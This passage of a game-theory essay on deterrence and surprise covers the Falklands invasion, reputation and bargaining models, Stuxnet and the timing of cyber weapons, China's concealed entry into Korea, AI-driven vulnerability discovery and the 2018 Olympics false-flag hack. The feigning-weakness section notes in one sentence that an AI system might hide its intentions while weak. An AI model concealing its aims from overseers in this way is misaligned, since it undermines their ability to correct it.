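Argentine minutes declassified in 2013 suggest that the junta decided to invade on 26 March. The crisis had begun on 19 March, when Argentine scrap-metal workers landed without permission on South Georgia, another British island. On 24 March the Comité Militar (1982) refused to withdraw them. Two days later the Military Committee (1982) told the foreign minister to delay answering Britain and avoid diplomatic trouble until 1, 2 or 3 April. Margaret Thatcher's archive, which holds a copy of the Argentine Junta's *Military Committee minutes No.4"M"/82* (1982),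 labels that meeting the decision to invade. Franks and colleagues believed that the order came no earlier than 31 March, and that violent demonstrations in Buenos Aires the night before had contributed to it. Given the earlier date, the demonstrations can't have caused the decision, though they may have made it harder to reverse.

### The signals Britain sent

In June 1981 the British government announced that it would withdraw HMS Endurance, an ice-patrol ship and the only naval vessel it regularly kept in the area. Lord Carrington, the foreign secretary, had warned that Argentina would see this as a sign that Britain was less committed to the islands. Argentine newspapers reported that Britain was abandoning the islands, and a British intelligence report that September cited an Argentine diplomatic view that the withdrawal was a deliberate political gesture.

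The link between other British signals and Argentine thinking is inferred. Britain responded weakly after Argentina set up a presence on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island, in 1976. It also planned to sell the aircraft carrier Invincible, kept selling arms to Argentina, and left many islanders without full citizenship under a new nationality law. Franks and colleagues thought these decisions may have cast doubt on Britain's willingness to defend the islands.

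Some public signs suggested that Britain would fight. More than 150 members of Parliament signed a motion about Endurance, and on 23 March 1982 a minister told Parliament that any British government had a duty to defend the islanders. The strongest earlier sign of British resolve was secret. In 1977 the previous government had sent two frigates and a nuclear-powered submarine to the area. The ships could have helped Britain in a battle, but Argentina didn't know about them, so they couldn't affect its estimate of whether Britain would fight. When officials mentioned the deployment to Carrington in March 1982, he asked whether the Argentines had known about it, and let the matter drop when he learned they hadn't.

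Before the landing, Britain had not decided how it would respond, so even a perfectly placed Argentine spy in London could have reported only the arguments for and against fighting. Thatcher told the inquiry that she could not have made a stronger threat until military chiefs had advised her and the Cabinet had agreed. A 1981 military paper had warned that even a large force might fail to retake the islands once Argentina held them. The Cabinet agreed to send the fleet only on the evening of 2 April, after the landing.

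### Putting a number on British resolve

The Unilateral Deterrence Game, from Zagare and Kilgour's *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), models this kind of decision. The book applies one theory to conflicts with and without nuclear weapons. In the game's third move, described earlier, an attacker that meets resistance either backs down or presses on. A determined attacker prefers to press on, and a hesitant one prefers to back down. The payoffs here are illustrative.

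| Outcome | How it comes about | Determined attacker | Hesitant attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | No challenge | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker wins | Target concedes | 10 | 10 |
| Target wins | Target resists, attacker backs down | −40 | −40 |
| Conflict | Target resists, attacker presses on | −15 | −60 |

The attacker doesn't know whether the target prefers fighting to conceding. Let p be the probability that the target prefers fighting, and suppose for now that only such a target resists. A determined attacker gains 10 if the target concedes and loses 15 if the target fights, so by the attack condition it should attack when p is below 10/25, or 0.4. A hesitant attacker would back down if the target resisted, losing 40, so its threshold is 10/50, or 0.2.

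Near the threshold, a small error in estimating p can reverse the attacker's choice. If a determined attacker estimates p at 0.35, it expects to gain 1.25 and attacks. If p is actually 0.45, it should expect to lose 1.25 and not attack.

The two thresholds divide the game into regions, which *Double deterrence* (Zagare, 2023) describes for the general case. When p is above 0.4, neither kind of attacker challenges. Between 0.2 and 0.4, only determined attackers do. Below 0.2, the outcome depends on the target's opinion of the attacker. If the target thinks the attacker is probably hesitant, it may resist even if it would hate to fight, hoping the attacker will back down, so hesitant attackers bluff only some of the time. If the target thinks the attacker is probably determined, every attacker challenges and the target usually gives way.

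Deterrence can also hold when p is below 0.4, if the attacker believes that even a target unwilling to fight would probably resist. So the same value of p is consistent with either peace or a challenge, and the theory does not determine which will occur.

The junta's witnesses put p far below these thresholds. If "almost impossible" means 5%, a determined attacker expects to gain 8.75, and the loss from a war would have to exceed 190 before attacking looked unwise. On that reading, the junta was either badly wrong about Britain or unlucky. Zagare's model allows for bad luck, because an attacker can be right that the target will probably concede and still face one that fights.

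The junta also misjudged how free it would be to back down. To use the occupation to negotiate, it had to be able to withdraw. After the landing, crowds celebrated across Argentina, and Galtieri made public promises that, according to the Rattenbach report, took away the government's room to negotiate. The Argentine Junta's *Military Committee minutes No.8"M"/82* (1982) record that the commanders decided on 3 April to reinforce the garrison, apparently after Thatcher had announced the task force. In the table, a hesitant attacker presses on instead of backing down when its loss from backing down rises from 40 to 70. The model treats these payoffs as fixed, but here the attack seems to have changed them.

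### Fighting for more than the islands

Fewer than 2,000 people lived on the Falklands, but Britain had reasons to fight beyond the value of the land. The islanders wanted to stay British and had strong support in Parliament, and a government that gave up the islands might have fallen. Conceding might also have encouraged neighbours that claimed other British territories, such as Gibraltar. Suppose the land was worth 3 to Britain, these other considerations were worth 9, and the losses from a war would be 10. An attacker that counted only the land would have thought Britain very unlikely to fight, since conceding would be better by 7. When the other considerations are included, fighting is better by 2.

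Game theorists have long asked whether it makes sense to fight one challenger to discourage others. Selten (1978), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain with shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. In the last town the chain will share, because there are no later rivals to deter. The last rival knows this, so a price war in the 19th town would not deter it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Every rival should therefore enter, and the chain should never fight. Selten accepted the logic but said that he would fight the early rivals if he were running the chain.

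*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolved the paradox by adding a small doubt about what the chain wants. The same reasoning works for a target facing two attackers in turn, each of which attacks only if the chance of resistance is below 20%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the target prefers fighting to conceding. Otherwise it is weak, meaning it would concede if it faced only one attacker.

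A weak target concedes to the second attacker because no other attacker will follow. The second attacker therefore stays away only if it believes there is at least a 20% chance that the target prefers fighting. If weak targets never fought the first attacker, a fight would convince the second that the target preferred fighting, so a weak target would gain by fighting. If weak targets always fought, a fight would reveal nothing and the second attacker's belief would stay at 5%. In equilibrium, weak targets fight just often enough that a fight raises this belief to 20%. By Bayes' rule, the total chance R of a fight against the first attacker satisfies 0.05/R = 0.2, so R = 0.25. This is above the 20% needed to deter an attack, so the first attacker stays away.

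A 5% chance that the target is truly willing to fight is enough to deter the first of several attackers, though it is far too low to deter a lone attacker. With n attackers still to come, the required probability is 0.2ⁿ, which is 20% for one, 4% for two and 0.8% for three. This assumes that the target gains more by deterring the next attacker than it loses by fighting. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar result in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*.

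An attacker that ignores its target's other enemies can therefore badly underestimate R. But real challengers may not draw the lesson these models assume. Zagare sees little evidence for the domino theory, the idea that a concession in one place invites challenges elsewhere. Even if the theory is false, an attacker needs to know whether the target's leaders believe it, because they will decide whether to fight.

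### When conceding saves strength

In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) replied to the reputation models. Fighting uses up resources, so a target with limited means may do better by conceding to one challenger and saving its strength for another.

For example, suppose the target loses 3 if it concedes to a first challenger and 4 if it fights. A second challenger then attacks with probability 0.5 if the target conceded and 0.2 if it fought. If the target would lose 10 in the second attack, its expected total loss is 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 if it concedes and 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 if it fights, so the effect on its reputation makes fighting worthwhile. But if the first fight would weaken the target so much that it would lose 25 in a second attack, its expected loss from fighting rises to 4 + 0.2 × 25 = 9, and conceding is better.

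The junta could have argued this about Britain. The British armed forces were concentrating on NATO, and according to the 1981 military paper, a force large enough to deter an invasion would tie up a significant part of the navy. An attacker in this position has to guess whether the target worries more that backing down will make it look weak or that fighting will weaken it.

Zagare (2023) models a second challenger that waits for the first to move. It can make its own demand if the target concedes to the first challenger, or join in if the target fights. The first challenger may be determined, hesitant, or cautious, and a cautious one presses on only if it expects the second to join. The three players' types combine into 36 versions of the game with full information, and the second challenger's type makes a significant difference in only 4 of them. Zagare was surprised by this result and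 concludes that a target should concentrate on deterring whoever moves first.

That advice depends on leaving out two of the effects already described. Zagare assumes that conceding to the first challenger doesn't make the target less credible to the second, which removes the reason to build a reputation. The most resolute targets in the game also prefer fighting both challengers to giving in to the first, so they have no reason to save their strength. Zagare says it is unclear how well the conclusion would hold up if this second assumption were weakened.

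### The threat to keep fighting

A target that resists at first may still be unwilling to fight for long. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) argue in *The Armed Peace* that a known wish for peace can make a surprise attack more attractive. Their work belongs to the bargaining model of war, which is used to explain why two sides fight when a settlement would spare both the losses of war.

In their model, two sides dispute a prize and can negotiate before every battle. Each battle uses up resources on both sides and may cause one of them to collapse. A side that attacks while the other is at peace runs no risk of collapse in that battle, so a settlement lasts only if each side expects a surprise attack to start a long and damaging war. But both know they would take the next good chance to make peace, so the threat of a long war is not credible, and each side expects to lose little by launching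 a surprise attack.

In their worked example, each side starts with resources of 30 and the prize is worth 12, so there are 72 units to divide. A battle uses up 1 unit from each side and has an 18% chance of ending in a collapse. A side that attacks by surprise has an immediate 18% chance of taking the 70 units left after the battle. That chance is worth 12.6, and what the attacker can expect later if the other side survives adds about 24.7. Each side therefore needs about 37.3 to keep the peace, but an equal split gives it only 36, so they fight.

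Each battle shrinks the total, which reduces the reward for surprise. After twelve battles, 48 units are left. The two sides together need just under 48 to keep the peace, so they settle. Each has lost 12 units fighting over a prize worth 12. If both could credibly threaten to fight until one side was exhausted, they could settle after five battles. The example makes a negotiated peace look more likely than it is, because the chance that neither side collapses in twelve battles is only 0.82¹², or about 9%.

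The junta relied on a similar weakness, expecting that Britain would prefer talks to war once the islands were occupied. The model fits the case only loosely in other ways, because both sides in it know everything about each other and either can launch the surprise attack. Britain had no comparable option against Argentina. Britain did negotiate through American and other mediators while its fleet sailed south, but its interest in a settlement did not stop it from fighting.

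### Wishful thinking or a reasonable gamble

Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist, argued in *Miscalculation in the South Atlantic* (1983) that the junta believed what it needed to believe, because the economy was failing, the regime was unpopular, and recovering the islands offered a way out. Leaders under that pressure discount signs that their plan will fail. The Argentine writer Juan Bautista Yofre also stresses domestic politics, arguing in extracts reported by MercoPress (2011) that the junta invaded to save a regime that was already exhausted by the end of 1981.

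Domestic pressure could have led the junta to invade even if it judged the danger accurately. If doing nothing would have left the junta 5 worse off, the threshold for a determined attacker rises from 0.4 to (10 + 5)/(10 + 15), or 0.6. But a junta that thought a British response almost impossible did not need to be desperate to find the attack attractive. Lebow claims that desperation produced the low estimate, which is harder to prove.

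The best evidence for Lebow's view is that the junta did little to check its estimate. In the directive that set out its strategy, the annex on the international situation contained only a note that the foreign minister would prepare it if the Military Committee thought it necessary. The planning team had no staff and could not consult specialists. When the commanders chose a date, they asked this team instead of the joint staff. The commission thought the joint staff should have concluded that Argentina could not hold the islands against Britain. Secrecy explains some of this, because a bloodless landing depended on surprise, but it doesn't explain why the junta set aside its own planners' warning.

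Admiral Jorge Anaya, who commanded the navy, gave a very different account in an article from Centro Naval, writing that by 26 March it was evident that Britain had planned and provoked a conflict. If the junta had believed this, it would have expected a fight and prepared for one, but the campaign plan suggests that it did neither.

Argentina's decision to invade was arguably reasonable, even though it failed. Britain had cut its forces in the region for years, its military doubted that it could retake the islands, and its Cabinet was undecided. Zagare cites research finding that a state's regional interests predict whether it will carry out a threat better than its bargaining tactics do. By that standard, Argentina had little reason to expect Britain to fight in the South Atlantic. Argentina's regime was desperate, but British officials misjudged their opponent too. They expected Argentina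 to cut services to the islands and go to the United Nations before using force, and Franks and colleagues thought this had been a reasonable view at the time.

The timing is harder to defend. Martin Middlebrook, a military historian, writes in *The Year of the Malvinas* that the junta planned to gain the islands by January 1983, using force only if diplomacy failed. Waiting would have given Britain time to withdraw HMS Endurance and carry out more of its planned naval cuts. Instead the junta brought the operation forward by about 45 days and sent poorly trained and equipped troops. It may have feared that the South Georgia crisis would bring British reinforcements and end its chance to seize the islands. By 29 March Britain had in fact ordered a submarine to sail.

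A single outcome can't show whether an estimate of 5% or 20% was foolish, because unlikely things happen. The junta is easier to fault for its lack of preparation, which was a mistake whatever the right estimate was. Suppose the true chance of a British fight was 45%, and better planning for a defence or a withdrawal had cut the loss from war from 15 to 8. The attack would then have been worth +1.9 on average instead of −1.25. The junta had reason to make such plans after its planners' warning, but began only after the landing.

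## Stuxnet: what an attack gives away and when to use a weapon that may work once

Argentina could not have hidden its landing, but the makers of Stuxnet wanted Iran to mistake their attack for equipment failure. The computer worm damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant while the control room kept receiving normal readings. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) reports that the worm escaped detection for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges.

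Copies of the worm eventually got out of the plant and spread over the internet, and newspapers began writing about it in 2010. In *Countdown to Zero Day*, Kim Zetter describes how researchers looking into an unexplained computer problem found a handful of malicious files on one of the machines. Press accounts name the United States and Israel as the makers, but Paulson and Griffin note in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that no government has formally accepted responsibility.

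It is unclear how much the attack achieved. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it delayed Iran's programme by about six months. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* is more cautious, because nobody has published how many controllers the worm infected, and the problems that inspectors reported in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

In August 2012 a cyber attack spread to 30,000 workstations at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. It did not reach the company's critical equipment, which ran on isolated networks, and the clean-up took four days. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the attack to Iran and place it in a wave of attacks that followed the exposure of Stuxnet. Mistakes in the program suggested haste, and they think Iran hurried because it wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive.

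The evidence that this was retaliation for Stuxnet is thin. It consists of the timing and a motive that Axelrod and Iliev introduce with the word "presumably". Even the timing is weak evidence, since the code had been public for two years. The timing fits better if Iran was reacting to a *New York Times* report of June 2012 that President Obama had ordered the attacks, but that is a guess. If this was retaliation, much of the harm fell on Saudi Arabia, which nobody had accused of making Stuxnet. An attacker that counted only harm to itself would have overlooked that harm.

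### Four leaks

An attack can reveal four things, not necessarily at the same time. Preparations may be visible in advance, as Argentina's were once its fleet had put to sea. Using a weapon may reveal the method of attack, which matters most when the victim can then repair the weakness. The victim may learn who the attacker is, and even if it can't tell, it may learn that somebody means it harm.

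With Stuxnet, all four stayed secret for 17 months. Iran mistook the attack for engineering trouble and so could not retaliate, which kept R close to zero while the secret lasted. When the code escaped, it revealed the means to everyone at once. It also showed that the attack was intentional, because such a program has to be written deliberately. Iran still had to infer who was responsible, which an attacker can make harder by planting false clues.

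Each kind of leak hurts the attacker differently. If preparations leak, the target can block the attack or strike first. If the means leak, the attacker loses later uses of the same weapon. A leak of identity raises the chance of retaliation, and a leak of intent leads the target to guard against other kinds of attack as well. Axelrod and Iliev also count one harm and one benefit beyond the effects on the target. Stuxnet broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer, but it alerted the owners of American infrastructure to their weaknesses. They suspect that the planners gave neither enough weight because they didn't expect the code to escape.

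### When to use it

Long before cyber weapons, *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) examined when to use a resource that may be lost once it is used. A government with a double agent or a cracked code can exploit it now and risk exposing it, or save it for a more important occasion. Axelrod illustrated the choice with a die game in which a player pays to keep waiting for a good roll. On average, acting on any roll earned $7, holding out for a six lost $3, and the best rule, acting on a three or higher, earned $8.25.

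The 2014 version applies this to flaws in a target's computers. Many such weapons rely on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The model needs these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | the stakes, or what using the weapon would gain this year |
| T | the threshold, or the lowest stakes at which the attacker uses it |
| G(T) | the average gain when the attacker does use it |
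| S | stealth, the chance that the weapon still works next year if the attacker uses it now |
| P | persistence, the chance that it still works next year if the attacker waits |
| w | the value today of a gain of 1 next year |

The attacker knows this year's stakes and the odds of each future level, but not when high stakes will come. Let V be the value of owning the weapon before this year's stakes are known. With probability Pr(s ≥ T) the attacker uses it, gains G(T) on average, and still has a working weapon next year with probability S. Otherwise it waits and still has the weapon with probability P. So

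V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

V is on both sides because a weapon that survives the year is worth the same again next year. Collecting the V terms gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, P is 0.8 and S is 0.4. With a threshold of 3, the attacker acts on a roll of 3 or more, which happens in two years out of three on average, and gains an average of 4.5 each time it acts. V is then 3 / (0.28 + 0.24), or about 5.77, the highest value any threshold gives.

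| Threshold | Chance of use in a year | Average gain per use | Value of the weapon | Value if each use also costs 2 in reprisals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 5.47 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 4.0 | 5.75 | 2.87 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.5 | **5.77** | 3.21 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.43 | **3.26** |
| 5 | 0.33 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 2.92 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 6.0 | 2.94 | 1.96 |

Using the weapon lowers its chance of surviving the year from P to S, which reduces its expected future value to the attacker by w(P − S)V, or 0.36 × 5.77 = 2.08. The threshold is 3 because that is the lowest level of stakes that exceeds this loss, with stakes of 2 falling just short.

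Persistence and stealth both make the weapon more valuable, but persistence raises the threshold for using it and stealth lowers it. In Axelrod and Iliev's tables, with S always half of P, a weapon that never expires on its own is worth saving for a roll of at least 4, and one with a P of 0.4 is worth using on any roll. With P fixed at 0.8, raising S to 0.7 also makes it best to act on any roll, because the attacker will probably get to use the weapon again. The attacker should wait for a higher roll when the stakes are occasionally enormous. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the threshold in the worked example rises from a roll of 3 to a roll of 4, which is worth 8.

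A quiet period is poor evidence of safety. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting an opponent's behavior when the stakes become large. The same warning applies to an attacker that forecasts retaliation from the target's record. A target that answered 3 of the last 10 provocations may have been saving its best means of retaliation for a bigger provocation than any of those ten.

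### Adding the cost of retaliation

The model leaves out retaliation. The last column of the table adds it as an illustration by subtracting an expected loss of 2 for each use, equivalent to, for example, a 20% chance of losing 10. The best threshold then rises to 4, and the weapon's value falls to 3.26.

The threat of reprisals lowers the payoff from each use by 2, but it raises the stakes at which the attacker breaks even by only about 1.1, from 2.08 to 3.17. The rise is smaller because the threat also applies to future uses, which makes the weapon less worth saving. An analyst who just added 2 to the old break-even point would overestimate the new one at 4.08 and expect this attacker to wait for stakes of 5.

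Suppose instead that the target retaliates only if it discovers the attack, and that discovery also makes the weapon useless. With S at 0.4, a reprisal that would inflict a loss of 3.33 has an expected loss of 2, as before. Raising S to 0.7 cuts the expected loss to 1 and makes the weapon more likely to remain usable. The weapon's value more than doubles, to 7.04, and the threshold falls from 4 to 2. This may be why Stuxnet's designers worked so hard to hide it.

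### Four cases and few measurements

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases without giving numbers for any of them. They argue that Stuxnet had fairly good stealth and that its persistence was low because it depended on four zero-days that somebody might find and repair. Since the stakes were also high, the best choice in the model is to use it as soon as possible, as apparently happened.

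Their own benchmark for persistence doesn't support the first step. Over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. At 5%, and if the flaws were independent, the chance that all four of the flaws Stuxnet used stayed secret for three years would be 0.95⁴, or 81%. Persistence could still have been low, because Iran might have changed its equipment in that time, but Stuxnet's reliance on four flaws isn't enough to show that it was. The high stakes alone could explain the early use.

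Stealth is no easier to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that the average zero-day attack lasts 312 days. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, S for a full year is about 0.31. But we can't infer much about one worm in one plant from an average over many attackers and victims.

The attack on Saudi Aramco had poor stealth, which favours waiting, so high stakes must explain why the attacker did not wait. China's alleged industrial espionage, which China denies, is harder to explain because its stealth was moderate and the stakes were ordinary. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China either expected its methods to stop working soon or counted on some victims being slow to notice.

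The fourth case involves trade. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, halted shipments, and Japan released the captain within three days. Other countries then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China wasted a weapon with high persistence and low stealth on a minor dispute. That conclusion now looks doubtful, because foreign manufacturers still depended on Chinese supplies when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, during its trade conflict with the United States.

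The model fits three of the cases only after Axelrod and Iliev infer the stakes, or the stealth and persistence, partly from the behaviour they want to explain. Because they also blame the decision-maker when the model doesn't fit the fourth case, almost any timing could pass their test.

Paulson and Griffin object that the stakes are too vague to use, since in a polarised government every situation counts as high-stakes. They also think that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's, and that the model encourages early use by ignoring the losses that follow discovery. Their example is the damage to relations between Germany and the United States after the alleged tapping of Chancellor Merkel's phone. They replace the stakes with a gain G and a loss L that can change over time. An attack at time τ is worth

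V(τ) = (Pw)^τ G(τ) + Σ wᵗ [E(Gₜ)S^(t−τ) + E(Lₜ)(1 − S^(t−τ))],

where the sum runs over every period t after τ and E means the expected value. The attacker keeps collecting gains while the attack stays hidden and suffers losses once it doesn't.

If gains and losses are constant, the best time to attack is either now or never. The Stuxnet example uses a gain of 5 per period, a loss of 2 per period after discovery, a 0.8 chance of staying undiscovered each period (S) and a discount factor of 0.9 (w). Later gains and later losses then come to about 12.9 each and cancel out. The first gain of 5 remains, so the attacker should act at once. If the loss were 3, the total would be −1.4 and the attacker should never use the weapon. The decision therefore depends on the size of the loss from retaliation, which the attacker would have to know quite accurately.

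The variant is also flawed because it multiplies only the first gain by persistence, so it still counts later gains from a weapon that may have stopped working before anyone used it. This may be why Paulson and Griffin find that persistence hardly affects the timing of Chinese espionage. They also simulate gains that change randomly over time, and find that large swings favour early attacks. But they pick the best moment in each run after seeing the whole run, which no attacker can do. Neither model can predict when an attack will happen, but both can show whether a change makes an attacker strike sooner or later, and rough estimates are enough for that.

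### Showing strength or hiding it

A target has a similar problem with its means of retaliation, because a secret weapon deters nobody. Suppose an attacker would gain 2 if the target didn't retaliate and lose 8 if it did, and believes the chance of retaliation is 15%. It expects to gain 0.5 on average, so it attacks. If the target has a secret weapon that raises the loss from retaliation to 18, the attack actually loses 1 on average, and the attacker would not have attacked had it known about the weapon.

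China accepted this disadvantage in Korea in 1950. American leaders were deciding whether to push into North Korea and unify the country, and had to predict whether China would intervene. China issued warnings, partly through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted, but made no visible preparations large enough for a war. In late November American commanders thought their side's more than 440,000 troops faced at most about 70,000 Chinese, but China had moved over 300,000 into North Korea. The soldiers hid by day, and those who had to march in daylight stood still whenever an aircraft appeared. General MacArthur launched an offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

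Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, since entering openly and early might have stopped the advance without a battle. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* offers a reason. If revealing the army had failed to deter the Americans, they could have bombed it before it fought or sent more troops of their own. In Slantchev's model, a state that knows its own strength makes a demand. Its opponent accepts or refuses, and if it refuses, it decides whether to arm before fighting. A strong state can make a large demand, which reveals its strength, or copy the modest demand of a weak state and keep the advantage of surprise.

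For example, suppose a strong state wins 90% of wars against an unprepared opponent and 60% against a prepared one, while a weak state wins 20% and 15%. Preparing uses resources worth a tenth of what is in dispute. The opponent gains from preparing only if it thinks the chance that the state is strong is above 20%. At 20%, preparing raises its chance of winning by an average of 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, which only matches the resources used. Suppose the opponent starts at 50%, and a weak state always makes a modest demand. A strong state can then feign weakness by making the same demand a quarter of the time. An opponent that sees a modest demand lowers its estimate to 0.125/0.625 = 20%, so it doesn't prepare.

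Strong states feign weakness less often when surprise is worth more. If preparation would cut the strong state's chance of winning to 35% instead of 60%, the opponent prepares as soon as it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the state is strong. The strong state can then feign weakness only 11% of the time without prompting the opponent to prepare.

The model explains why China's secrecy could make sense, but it isn't evidence that Chinese leaders reasoned this way. It also explains why an attacker shouldn't treat a lack of visible preparation as proof that the target won't fight. The same caution applies to an AI system that might hide its intentions while it is weak.

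Some weapons depend on secrecy even more than China's army did, because an enemy that learns of them can make them useless. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. A spy ring, rather than an attack, revealed the tracking to the Soviet Union, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

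Green and Long advise hiding a capability that would be hard to replace and easy to counter. They cite CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, which the Soviet Union could probably have blocked fairly easily. By contrast, the United States published its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, likewise concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability they could duplicate, or one the adversary may be unable to counter.

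A state can reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false technical details. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach and notes that secrecy can also keep forces from practising with a weapon, so they may use it badly. But a state can easily claim to have a secret weapon, so the target may have to reveal some of the secret before an attacker believes the claim.

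### AI and the life of a secret flaw

Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more searching for software flaws would lower a weapon's persistence, the chance that it will still work later if left unused, and that attackers would then use their weapons sooner and for smaller stakes. They were writing about a market of human researchers, and AI has since made the search much cheaper. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, Anthropic's model Mythos found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen others, for about $20,000 of computing.

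Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that publicly disclosed flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Microsoft fixed more than 600 in July alone, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The increase that matters most for persistence is in severe flaws at least ten years old. Among flaws whose code Lbath and colleagues could date, people reported these 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025.

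Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, which puts P at 0.94. As a rough calculation, if that rate rose 6 to 11 times, to between 34% and 63%, P would fall to between 0.66 and 0.37. In the die game, with S again half of P, the best threshold would drop from 3 to 2 or 1. A weapon that needed four such flaws would have at most a 19% chance of lasting a year. P would probably fall less for obscure industrial equipment, because people search it for flaws less than they search browsers and operating systems. Lbath and colleagues could also date only 2–3% of the flaws outside the Linux kernel.

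In some recent cases, several people have found the same flaw within days or weeks of each other. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher, Himanshu Anand, who reported a serious flaw in an online store and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. In August 2026, researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif and OpenAI's researchers both identified one of them on 11 August. A third team, at the firm Wiz, independently found the flaw, which had been in the code for more than a decade, on 19 August, according to OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026).

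An attacker can keep using a rediscovered flaw until the target installs a fix. The PHP fix took another two months. Lbath and colleagues found that in one large disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Outside maintainers fixed only 5–26% of the flaws that finders sent them in bulk. Persistence has therefore fallen less than the surge in discoveries suggests.

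An attacker can also use AI to replace weapons it loses. Suppose it has an even chance of finding a substitute whenever a weapon stops working. In the original die game, P rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and S from 0.4 to 0.7, so the attacker risks less by using the weapon now. The best threshold falls from 3 to 2. Faster discovery by defenders and faster replacement by attackers both favour using weapons when the stakes are smaller.

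It is uncertain whether attackers have started to behave this way. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) cites Google figures showing that attackers used an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and eleven a month in 2026, with 22 in August. That rise fits the prediction, but it would also happen if attackers had more flaws to use. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of exploited flaws that were already being exploited by the day of disclosure has stayed at 24–30% since 2022, with no trend.

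Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 large American organisations that received early access to Mythos. Their disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to those of Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The share of flaws that attackers were already using at disclosure fell by about 70%, but the number of such flaws did not change. Mosk takes the lower share as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did, but the share can also fall because firms disclose more flaws. If a firm goes from disclosing 100 flaws to disclosing 250, and attackers are using one in each case, the share falls by 60% without any attacker losing a weapon. The extra repairs may have removed flaws that attackers would have found later, but they haven't yet visibly reduced the stock that attackers already hold.

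Specialists interviewed by Reuters for *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* agreed that defenders have less time than before, but disagreed about whether a wave of successful attacks would follow. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) gives one reason to doubt that it would. Many attacks on companies exploit known flaws that the companies have been slow to fix, and an attacker who relies on those flaws does not give away a secret by using them.

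## The hack of the 2018 Winter Olympics: whom the target will blame

Hackers disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. They could not expect to hide the attack, as Stuxnet's makers had hidden theirs on Iran, so they tried to shift the blame to somebody else. Internet access and broadcast systems failed that evening, and many spectators could not print their tickets, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’ and tried to make it look like North Korea did it*. Some analysts thought the hack was itself retaliation against the International Olympic Committee for banning Russia's team over doping.

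About two weeks later, anonymous American intelligence officials told the Washington Post that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was responsible. SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) reports that the hackers had used North Korean internet addresses to make the attack look like North Korea's. They may have broken into as many as 300 computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Spies* (2018).

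Formal accusations came more than two and a half years after the hack. In October 2020 the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) said that the GRU had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. SecurityWeek reports that Britain's cyber security agency had "high confidence" that the culprit was GRU unit 74455. The same month an American grand jury charged six Russians over the Olympics hack and other attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020). Dawn notes that Moscow has repeatedly denied such allegations.

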